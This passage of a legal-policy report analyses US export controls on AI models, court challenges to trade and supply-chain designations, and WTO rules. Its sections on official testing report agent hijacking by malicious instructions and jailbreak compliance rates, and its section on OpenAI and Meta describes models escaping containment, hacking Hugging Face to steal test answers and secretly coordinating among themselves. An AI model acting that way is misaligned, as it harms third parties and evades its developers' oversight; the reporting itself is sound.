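His other authority was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. In a bipartisan U.S. House of Representatives letter (2026), four members asked whether Lutnick had followed the interagency review and public notice that the section requires before Commerce identifies a technology as emerging. Kessler's later testimony suggests that Lutnick had not. Kessler said that "is informed" letters do not need such a review, but this is a weak answer if the letter also relied on section 4817, which does require one.

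The government's best argument is about the models' output. The regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and those items include some tools for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein suggests that if a foreign user got instructions for building such a tool from a model, the instructions might be controlled technology, and the developer would clearly have released them. The government could then argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block such instructions and that only a ban on all foreign access would. Rozenshtein therefore considers the legal basis at least plausible.

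The argument depends on how well the safeguards worked, which the two sides disputed. It also fits the letter poorly, because Lutnick required a licence for the models rather than for particular kinds of answer, and he did not identify the controlled items that the answers might help someone build.

The government could also argue that access to a model might slowly transfer the technology through distillation, in which a foreign laboratory puts enough questions to the model to train its own on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to ordinary software. An engineer can, with effort, work back from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, to something like the source code that programmers write, yet the rules on deemed exports do not cover object code. This is a good reply for foreigners inside the United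 States, but it is less helpful for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country can still be an export.

The same essay suggests that Anthropic might rely on an exemption for software that has already spread widely. Doing so would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's best argument, which is that users never receive the software.

When BIS restricted rented chips in November 2026, it avoided part of the problem by requiring whoever ships the servers abroad to get a licence. Running a model in an American data centre involves no such shipment. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a general control based on technical thresholds. This would not settle whether remote access is an export, but other developers would at least know when to expect restrictions.

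### The customer's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Anthropic's Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the government in Washington, asking the judge to cancel the order (*Legion Legaltech v. United States*, reported by The Next Web, 2026). Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also claimed that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which American sanctions law protects from certain controls.

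Spencer Fane, which represented Legion, explains in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that Legion dropped the case once Anthropic had restored access. The court therefore never decided whether the order was lawful. Kessler evidently thinks the power remains available. S&P Global reported that he told Congress BIS can restrict the spread of models whose developers skip the government's voluntary review before release.

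### What official testers found about DeepSeek

In September 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

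Lutnick said the report showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". He did not announce any restriction on DeepSeek's chips. The interagency committee later approved DeepSeek for the Entity List, but officials' accusations in the press do not concern these test results.

CAISI (2026) tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the best American models. It estimated that the model would solve 32% of a set of difficult cybersecurity exercises, compared with 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These results measure the model's ability, which does not determine whether it is safe.

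The Department of Homeland Security eventually placed a formal restriction on DeepSeek. It signed the order on 24 July 2026 under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing and published it on 19 October, according to The Insider's *США запретили федеральным ведомствам пользоваться китайским ИИ DeepSeek*, a Russian-language report based on Bloomberg's. Civilian federal agencies must remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' services that use its models, and may not buy either.

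The main reason was that sensitive data might reach the Chinese authorities. The department also mentioned "multiple threat vectors", so the security tests may have played some part. China's commerce ministry called the measure discriminatory and demanded that the United States revoke it. The order does not affect the chips DeepSeek can buy. A government may reasonably be stricter about the software it uses than about what it lets others trade.

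### What they found about Kimi K3

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a joint assessment of the model's hacking abilities, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test measured how far a model could get towards exploiting 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% scored by Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model until then. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

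In the other test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest models did so in six and seven. The simulated network had no active defenders, so success does not mean a model could break into a well-protected company.

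Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. An ordinary criminal would have to get past those safeguards, so the results exaggerate how much less useful Kimi K3 would be to one. The Decoder reported that AISI also warned that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The risk is irreversible because nobody can recall a model's weights after people have downloaded them.

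The Trump administration considered several responses to Chinese models around the time of Kimi K3's release, including limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings. The Commerce Department had considered adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List the year before. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) wrongly describes such a listing as a way to block American access to the laboratories' technology.

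The White House also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that Chinese developers could face sanctions for this kind of theft. Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported that by November officials had not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies over the issue, and were instead discussing whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

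The government restricted Fable 5, which had strong safeguards by Anthropic's account, but not Kimi K3, whose safeguards failed in official tests. Two differences may explain this. Fable 5 was more capable, so a flaw in it could do more harm. Commerce could also make Anthropic switch Fable 5 off, while it had no such power over copies of Kimi K3, an open Chinese model. Chip controls could make it harder for Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, to train its next model, but the United States already applies those controls to Chinese companies in general, without having to find that any of them is unsafe.

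### The OpenAI and Meta incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were taking a cybersecurity test and tried to steal the answers. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face counted tens of thousands of automated actions. In August, Fortune reported that OpenAI had since found that the models had used an internal messaging board to help each other without the company's knowledge.

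OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and Anthropic found that its models had hacked three organisations. On 5 August Meta announced that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Meta and Anthropic incidents to configuration errors that left the models connected to the internet. OpenAI's models, by contrast, found a previously unknown vulnerability and used it to get out.

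Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, object to descriptions of the OpenAI models as having "gone rogue". OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and put them in an environment that was not properly isolated, and the models followed their instructions to find complex routes through a computer system. Five Democratic senators stressed instead, in a U.S. Senate letter (2026), that nobody had instructed the models to attack another company. Both accounts seem accurate, and in both OpenAI failed to contain its models.

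The federal government first responded by monitoring the situation (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing on 31 July. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general opened an inquiry (Whitford, 2026, *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack*), and members of a Senate subcommittee sent OpenAI questions (Law360, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*). After Meta's announcement, another U.S. Senate letter (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose incidents.

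There is no public sign that the government responded with a licence requirement or a limit on chips. "Is informed" letters are private, so it could have sent one, but a shutdown like Anthropic's would have been hard to hide.

Anthropic faced a worldwide shutdown over a jailbreak that may have revealed only minor flaws, a much harsher response than the letters that followed an actual break-in at another company. Some commentators suspected that the government had singled Anthropic out over its quarrel with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, which did nothing to dispel that suspicion. The five senators asked the administration how it would ensure consistent treatment of developers whose models have comparable abilities.

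Politics may well have played a part, but the law also made a similar response to OpenAI difficult. Export controls govern what reaches foreigners, and the break-in happened during OpenAI's own testing, before any foreign customer was involved. Commerce could have tried to bar foreigners from using the models, as it did with Anthropic, but this would not have made OpenAI's test environment more secure. Taking away OpenAI's computing power would have addressed the problem more directly, but officials would have had no obvious export-control power to do so, because BIS cannot put an American company on the Entity List and OpenAI can rent chips that are already in the United States.

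## Can a developer challenge the label in court?

A developer can sue over most American labels, and several companies have won. Its chances of winning depend more on which list it is on than on whether the accusation is true. Judges review the Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies much as they review other government decisions, but they hardly review the Entity List, which is the one that cuts off access to chips.

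Most rulings so far concern companies other than AI developers, including makers of drones, yarn and medicines. The main exception is Anthropic, which challenged two supply-chain-risk designations in 2026, winning one case and losing the other.

### Who can sue, and with what rights

A company that sues the government must have standing, meaning that the government has caused it a real injury that a court could remedy. A listed developer can usually show this because it loses suppliers or contracts. Standing is harder to show for a developer that officials have accused but not listed. The committee approved DeepSeek for the Entity List in 2025, but BIS has not published the entry, so a judge has no listing to cancel.

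The government may also argue that a company has sued too early. It argued this when Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, challenged its place on the 1260H list. The Pentagon pointed out that Hesai had not named any government contract it wanted and could not get. Judge Garcia, writing for the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected this argument in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). The court held that Hesai could already sue because it had lost the right to compete for contracts on the same terms as everyone else.

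Delay can also be a problem, because the Pentagon issues a new list every year. It published one in June 2026, after the D.C. Circuit had heard arguments from Hesai and the drone maker DJI about older listings. The court still decided both cases, reasoning that an old listing may keep harming a company's reputation and that the Pentagon might repeat its mistakes.

A foreign company may also have no constitutional rights to assert. In a 1999 case brought by an Iranian opposition group, the D.C. Circuit held that a foreign organisation with no property or presence in the United States has no constitutional rights. In 2001 it recognised the due process rights of a related group that had an office in Washington.

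A Chinese laboratory without American staff, offices or property may have no constitutional claim, however unfair the procedure was. This matters less for the 1260H list, which covers only companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States, than for the Entity List, which has no such condition.

### Why the Entity List is the hardest to attack

Companies usually challenge American agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary, lacks adequate evidence or exceeds the agency's powers. But the Export Control Reform Act, the legal basis for the Entity List, excludes most decisions from this kind of review. A listed company must instead seek "ultra vires" review and show that the agency acted outside its legal powers.

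In July 2020, Commerce listed Changji Esquel, a textile company with a spinning mill in Xinjiang, along with ten other Chinese companies, and accused it of using forced labour. Changji denied the accusation, petitioned for relief without success, and asked a district court to suspend the listing while its case continued. The court refused, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in July 2022.

In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), Judge Katsas explained that the agency must have plainly violated a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute. An ordinary misreading of the statute is not enough. He quoted an earlier judge's description of such a claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate attempt with little chance of success.

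Changji mainly argued that Commerce could not list a company for human rights abuses, the reason for its own listing. It inferred this from a provision that requires Commerce to list foreign parties that threaten the United States. The provision refers to a paragraph about weapons, terrorism, dangerous military programmes and critical infrastructure, while the protection of human rights appears in a different paragraph.

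Katsas relied on another provision, which lets Commerce take any other action needed to carry out the statute unless a law prohibits it. He found no law that prohibited listing human rights abusers. He also held that courts owe the government extra deference when it interprets statutes about foreign policy and national security. Changji's reading was not absurd, but it rested on an inference from silence, which falls well short of a clear prohibition.

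The company had even less success disputing the facts. BIS's own regulation requires "specific and articulable facts" for a listing, and Changji complained that Commerce had not provided any. Katsas doubted that an agency's violation of its own regulation could ever support an ultra vires claim. Even if it could, he held, the court would not examine the evidence or the quality of the explanation. A listed company therefore has little hope of getting a judge to check whether officials applied the reasonable-cause test, as they are supposed to.

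Zhipu would probably do worse in court than Changji. Changji argued that it fell outside the paragraph, which covers concerns such as military programmes, whereas BIS accused Zhipu of advancing China's military modernisation. Zhipu replied that its listing has no factual basis, but that is the kind of complaint the court declined to consider.

If BIS listed a developer because its AI was dangerous in itself, the developer could point out that the statute's stated purposes do not mention unsafe AI. But it would then face the same catch-all provision that Changji did. The government could also describe a model that is good at hacking as a threat to critical infrastructure, which the statute does mention.

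In 2024 the Supreme Court made some challenges to agencies easier by ending *Chevron* deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. This probably does little to help listed companies, because Katsas applied a separate test that was already harder for challengers than *Chevron*. The Supreme Court repeated the football comparison in 2025, in a case about storing nuclear waste.

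### The fight over YMTC's file

A listed company may want to see the evidence behind its listing even if no judge will weigh it. BIS listed YMTC, a Chinese maker of memory chips, in December 2022. In September 2023, YMTC's law firm, Husch Blackwell, used the Freedom of Information Act to request the final proposal that the listing committee had received, with its attachments.

BIS found 553 pages and at first withheld all of them, according to WorldECR's *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents* (2025). It later released ten pages in full and 124 in part, then seven more. It argued that much of the rest was top secret and that the Export Control Reform Act required confidentiality.

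In October 2025 Judge John Bates found both of BIS's explanations inadequate. BIS had asserted that disclosure would gravely damage national security but had not explained how. It had also read the confidentiality provision too broadly, given the statute's stated policy that export controls should be transparent. But he did not order BIS to release the file. He denied both sides' requests for judgment and declined to inspect the documents himself at that stage.

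Two years after YMTC's lawyers asked for the file, they had won a ruling that BIS must better justify its secrecy. The file would be of limited use in a lawsuit like Changji's, where the court won't review the facts. It would be more useful in a request for removal, because YMTC would know which of the committee's concerns to answer.

### Challenges to the Pentagon's list

Courts review the 1260H list under ordinary administrative law. The standard favours the government, which needs only evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate. Companies have still won several cases against the Pentagon, mainly because its evidence was weak.

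The phone maker Xiaomi won the first important case, in March 2021, over an older version of the list. The Pentagon had based the designation largely on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder. Judge Rudolph Contreras found that this evidence probably did not justify calling Xiaomi a military company, and noted that both technologies were becoming standard in consumer electronics. He suspended the designation, and two months later the Pentagon agreed to remove it.

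An AI developer would find this ruling useful because the Pentagon's evidence against Xiaomi included the company's investment in AI. BIS's published reason for listing Zhipu was not much more specific. But Zhipu cannot use the same argument to challenge its place on the Entity List, because no judge will weigh BIS's evidence as Contreras weighed the Pentagon's.

On 7 August 2026 Chief Judge James Boasberg suspended the Pentagon's designation of WuXi AppTec, which does research and manufacturing for drug companies. He compared the designation to a "scarlet letter" at the start of his opinion in *Wuxi Apptec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026). The Pentagon had given three reasons for the designation, and Boasberg found the factual support for all three deficient (Ropes & Gray, 2026). His order is preliminary. He held that WuXi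 was likely to win and barred the Pentagon from enforcing the designation while the case continues.

A week later, DJI mostly lost its challenge in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). The Pentagon had found that DJI knowingly received assistance through China's military planning apparatus, because a Chinese agency had recognised the company as a "National Enterprise Technology Center". DJI, one of 1,636 companies with that status, argued that the evidence showed only that it was eligible for subsidies. Garcia accepted the Pentagon's inference that DJI was receiving them.

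DJI also complained that the Pentagon had not listed Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell, which DJI said had the same status. Garcia replied that the Pentagon need not investigate every comparable company before listing one. That reply would not fully answer a similar complaint from Zhipu about DeepSeek, because officials did consider DeepSeek's case. But a court would be unlikely to hear Zhipu's complaint, because it would concern the Entity List.

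DJI won on one point, which concerned secret evidence. Both sides assumed that the Pentagon had to show that DJI contributed to China's defence industrial base. The Pentagon had redacted all of its explanation except the heading, and the district judge had relied instead on facts from elsewhere in the report. Garcia held that a court may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave, and sent the issue back.

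The Pentagon may still win on secret evidence that the judge has read but DJI never gets to answer. Since 2024 the statute has let the Pentagon show classified information to the judge alone. The district judge may now read the blacked-out pages and decide whether DJI or its lawyers can see any of them.

### The right to be heard before listing

DJI had also argued that the Pentagon violated its right to due process by listing it without warning. To claim this right, a company must show that its reputation was damaged and that it either lost a legal right, such as eligibility for government contracts, or was largely shut out of its business by the stigma. DJI argued only that it had been largely shut out, which was a mistake because it had about 90% of the world's consumer drone market.

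Four days later, Hesai won on the first argument. Garcia held that the Pentagon should have warned Hesai of the listing in advance, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply, at least in writing. The Pentagon had objected that companies might use the warning to hide their ties to the Chinese government, but it had not explained how Hesai, a publicly traded company already on the list, would do so.

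The Pentagon also argued that a warning would have made no difference, since Hesai had not identified any evidence it would have submitted. Garcia refused to assume this, because Hesai could hardly have prepared a proper answer to evidence it had not seen. Hesai won its appeal, but Garcia left the listing in place while the Pentagon corrected the procedure.

Part of Garcia's reasoning might help a developer on the Entity List. He relied on *Wisconsin v. Constantineau*, a 1971 case in which a police chief had put up notices in liquor shops forbidding them to sell to a named woman. The Supreme Court held that she had a right to be heard before he posted them. An Entity List entry is rather similar because it publicly names a buyer and forbids others to sell to it.

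The developer would still need an American presence, and would have to persuade a judge that it had a right to buy controlled goods and has lost it. The government would also have a better reason for secrecy than it had against Hesai, because a developer that knew a listing was coming could order as many chips as possible before it took effect. Changji's lawsuit included a due process claim, but the company did not rely on it when asking for an injunction, so the D.C. Circuit did not decide the point.

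Alibaba, which the Pentagon listed in June 2026, won a narrower victory on 26 October. It obtained an injunction against limits on lobbying, but the listing stayed in place.

Alibaba may have more trouble than Xiaomi did getting its listing removed, because Congress broadened the criteria in 2024. They now cover some companies merely affiliated with China's industry ministry, and the Pentagon considers Alibaba one of them. A judge can ask whether there is evidence of an affiliation. If there is, arguing that the affiliation is weak evidence of military work does not help Alibaba much.

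### Two opposite rulings on Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over a contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, which prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts.

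The first law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, dates from 2011 and concerns the risk that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She read it as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, and insisting on contract terms does not make a supplier an adversary.

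The second law, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, and its list of harmful acts ends with "or otherwise manipulate". On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld Hegseth's designation under this law, two to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas, who wrote the *Changji* opinion, also wrote this one.

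Katsas held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. According to the National Law Review, he reasoned that section 4713 concerns what a supplier does to a product's function, regardless of motive. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", as quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). He also thought Lin had reasonably found no bad motive under section 3252. A designation therefore requires bad intent under section 3252 but, for now, not under section 4713.

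Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive acts, like the sabotage and malicious functions listed just before it. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk designation as a national security threat (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

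Henderson's reading seems more natural. "Otherwise" suggests another act of the same general kind, and a statute about sabotage is an odd place to regulate published terms of use. The majority's best reply is that Congress wrote "any person" and "manipulate" in 2018, when it already had a law about adversaries and subversion. The different wording suggests a different meaning, but not necessarily one this broad.

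The majority's reading could cover many suppliers. The National Law Review gives the example of an online software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. Developers routinely train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so the reading could also cover nearly every commercial AI developer and make a safety measure the reason for calling a developer a security risk.

### What the definitions do not explain

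The two courts also disagreed about whether Hegseth had met a requirement separate from the definitions. Both laws allow a designation only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Lin found that Hegseth had merely recited this requirement. His notices to Congress discussed no alternatives, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude.

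Lin and the D.C. Circuit also disagreed about how much Anthropic could do to the Pentagon's systems. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic could not alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new model first. The government eventually dropped its claim to the contrary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the D.C. Circuit still saw a risk because Anthropic trains its models and might later send the Pentagon altered versions.

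These findings are compatible because Anthropic could not interfere with a model during an operation but could train a later model to refuse more requests. The Pentagon could reasonably care about that possibility. But as Lin noted, it could also decline to install the later model, so it is hard to see why the problem needed an emergency designation.

The rulings conflict directly on free speech. Lin held that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the government. Under Secretary Emil Michael called the company hostile in the memorandum justifying the designation, but a day after the formal decision he emailed Anthropic to say that they were "very close" to a deal. Hegseth had earlier threatened to force Anthropic to supply its models, saying they were essential to national security, and Lin concluded that he had not really feared sabotage.

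The D.C. Circuit majority found no such retaliation. It thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and noted that officials had kept doing business with the company through years of its public advocacy. Even if that explains the exclusion from Pentagon contracts, it may not explain why Hegseth also ordered defence contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. The government conceded in California that he had no statutory authority for that order.

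The courts also differed on due process. Lin, citing *Hesai*, held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply before the designation. The D.C. Circuit thought a chance to reply afterwards was enough, because the Pentagon had a legitimate need to act quickly. When it refused to suspend the designation in April, the court had stressed that the country was in an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

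The D.C. Circuit's two rulings are in tension. In August it required the Pentagon to warn Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, before listing it, but in September it excused the Pentagon from warning Anthropic, an American AI company. Urgency may justify the difference. But the majority also reasoned that a warning would not have changed Hegseth's decision, according to a quotation in Anthropic's petition for rehearing (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Garcia had refused to assume that a warning would have made no difference in Hesai's case.

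### Where the Anthropic cases stand

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). That argument is surprising, because the ruling might cover every supplier of software to the government.

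Frazier criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary and argues that Congress had different threats in mind (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Three cases are a small sample, but the conflict with *Hesai* gives the judges a good reason to rehear the case.

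In California, the government appealed Lin's temporary order in April, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief to the D.C. Circuit. Lin then made her ruling permanent. There had been no further action in that case by October, when the National Law Review published the law firm commentary *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Lin's judgment removes the wider bans.

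In the table below, three of the nine rulings stopped a designation from applying, and none of those three concerned the Entity List.

| Case | Restriction | What the court held | Did the restriction stay in place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi (March 2021) | Predecessor of the 1260H list | Evidence probably inadequate | No |
| Changji Esquel (July 2022) | Entity List | No clear breach of the statute; no review of the facts | Yes |
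| YMTC's file (October 2025) | Entity List | BIS had not justified its secrecy; no order to release the file | Yes (not at issue) |
| WuXi AppTec (7 August 2026) | 1260H list | All three reasons probably inadequate | Suspended while the case continues |
| DJI (14 August 2026) | 1260H list | Due process claim failed; lower court must reconsider the blacked-out finding | Yes |
| Hesai (18 August 2026) | 1260H list | Company had a right to notice, unclassified evidence and a chance to reply | Yes |
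| Anthropic, California (27 August 2026) | Section 3252 designation and wider bans | Unlawful under the statute and the Constitution | No |
| Anthropic, D.C. Circuit (25 September 2026) | Section 4713 designation | Lawful; no bad intent needed | Yes (rehearing request pending in November) |
| Alibaba (26 October 2026) | 1260H list | Injunction against limits on lobbying | Yes |

### When does a restriction count as punishment?

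The US Constitution forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish a named party without a trial. To decide whether a law punishes, courts consider whether the restriction resembles traditional punishments, such as banishment or exclusion from a profession, whether it reasonably serves a purpose other than punishment, and whether the legislature meant to punish.

Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, raised this objection after Congress barred federal agencies from using its products in 2017. The D.C. Circuit rejected it the next year. The court reasoned that Congress had grounds to fear the Russian government would use the software to reach American government computers, that the ban was a sensible way to prevent this, and that Kaspersky could still sell to everyone else.

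Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, lost a similar case in Texas in 2020. Congress had barred agencies from buying its equipment and from contracting with certain companies that used it. The judge accepted that Congress had singled Huawei out, but held that the law guarded against a risk rather than punishing past conduct.

Both companies had lost customers, a milder harm than losing a vital supply. If Congress forbade anyone to provide computing power to a named developer, the developer could argue that this was more like exclusion from a profession. Congress would then need a stronger justification for such a severe measure. It would probably have one if the developer's next model posed a serious danger, since the law's purpose would be to stop that model from being trained.

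Courts have generally applied the ban on bills of attainder only to legislatures. BIS and the Pentagon are executive agencies, so a developer they list needs another argument. An American company can claim that officials retaliated against it for its speech, as Anthropic did. Just Security argued that Hegseth exceeded his authority under both supply-chain laws, but a retaliation claim can succeed even if the statute authorises the restriction.

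Angry statements by officials can help prove such a claim. President Trump had called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs", and Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" when he announced the designation. Lin treated the announcement as evidence that Hegseth wanted to make an example of the company. The D.C. Circuit viewed the same dispute as a customer rejecting a supplier's terms. Whether an executive restriction counts as punishment may therefore depend on how much judges believe the officials' stated reasons.

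Foreign developers can rarely use this argument. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no free speech rights under the US Constitution. BIS's chief, Jeffrey Kessler, therefore took little legal risk when he spoke of "malign purposes" in announcing the listing of Chinese AI developers.

### Europe's duty to give reasons

European courts hold governments to a stricter standard when they sanction someone. The leading case concerns Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU froze in 2001 because a United Nations committee had linked him to al-Qaeda. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the measure against him because the EU had not told him the evidence against him, so he could not defend himself and no court could properly review the case. The judges let the freeze continue for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure.

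The EU then gave Kadi a summary of reasons and kept him on the list. In a second ruling, in 2013, the Court of Justice held that the reasons must be specific and that the authorities must prove them if he disputes them. At least one reason must have a solid factual basis and be enough to justify the listing. The EU may withhold some evidence from the listed person on security grounds if the court agrees that those grounds are genuine. If the EU also withholds the evidence from the court, the judges must decide without it.

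Zhipu's listing would probably fail this test, because BIS's one-sentence explanation gave the company almost nothing specific to disprove. The EU's reasons for sanctioning the Russian facial-recognition companies NtechLab and Tevian at least included a claim about how the authorities had used their technology, which the companies could dispute in court.

European law is more generous only in some respects. The EU need not warn a party before first freezing its assets, since a warning would give the party time to move them, whereas the Pentagon must normally warn a company like Hesai. EU governments can also relist a party on new grounds after losing in court, and have often done so. The *Kadi* rulings concern EU sanctions, but national authorities decide on most export licences in Europe. If one of them refused a licence to sell chips to a developer, the developer would normally have to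 sue in that country's courts.

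## Does trade law let a state supply one developer and refuse another?

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules forbid most export bans but make an exception for a state protecting its security. A state that refuses chips to a developer supplying a rival's army could probably rely on that exception. If the state's only objection is that the developer's AI is dangerous, it would probably need a different exception, for protecting human life and health. That exception would be hard to use if the state did not restrict equally dangerous domestic firms. No WTO panel has ruled on a security-based export control, so these are predictions.

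### Two duties owed to countries

The main treaty is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, which covers goods, including chips. Under Article I, the most-favoured-nation rule, a state that gives exports to one country an advantage, such as freedom from licensing, must give the same advantage to like products going to every other member. Article XI forbids quantitative restrictions, meaning limits on imports or exports other than duties, taxes and charges. These include limits imposed through "quotas, import or export licences or other measures".

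Neither Article I nor Article XI protects developers as such. Suppose the United States supplied every laboratory in Canada except an imaginary one called Larkspur. Canada would struggle under Article I, which compares countries, because most Canadian buyers could buy as freely as French ones. It would have a stronger case under Article XI, which requires no comparison. A licence that officials may refuse restricts exports to Canada even if only one customer needs it.

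GATT protects the conditions of competition, so a complaining state need not prove that it lost trade. The United States would therefore probably fail if it argued that Canada loses nothing because the chips Larkspur cannot buy will go to other Canadians.

Renting computing power is a service, so it falls under a separate agreement, the General Agreement on Trade in Services, which has a similarly worded security exception. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access requires whoever ships the servers to get a licence, so a state could still challenge it under GATT.

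Only governments can bring WTO disputes. The Congressional Research Service's *Dispute Settlement in the WTO and U.S. Trade Agreements* explains that some investment treaties let a foreign investor take a host government to arbitration directly. But a developer that only wants to buy chips has usually invested nothing in the country refusing it, so it has to persuade its own government to bring a WTO case, and that government may have other priorities. South Korea challenged Japan's controls on three chipmaking materials in 2019, then withdrew the case in 2023 before any panel had ruled.

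### China's complaint about the chip controls

China began WTO dispute DS615 on 12 December 2022, two months after the United States restricted chip exports to all of China. It revised the complaint in February 2023 and added to it in September 2023 and January 2025. The complaint covers both the countrywide rules and the decisions that put Chinese companies on the Entity List, so it also concerns individual developers.

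China mainly claims that the United States violates Article I by treating exports to China worse than exports elsewhere, and Article XI by restricting them. It also alleges that American officials told certain chip companies to apply for licences before the new requirements were published, and that they do not administer the rules impartially. Other claims concern patents, investment and services. In 2025 China added that applications to supply some other countries receive a presumption of approval, and objected to the licence requirement that depends on where a buyer's parent company has its headquarters. It argues that the real aim of the controls is to preserve American technological leadership.

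The United States agreed to talks but replied that national security raises "political matters not susceptible to review" by the WTO. Its ambassador, María Pagán, repeated this position in a letter accepting Taiwan's request to join the talks (Pagán, 2023). The United States rejected a similar request from Russia, partly because of the invasion of Ukraine.

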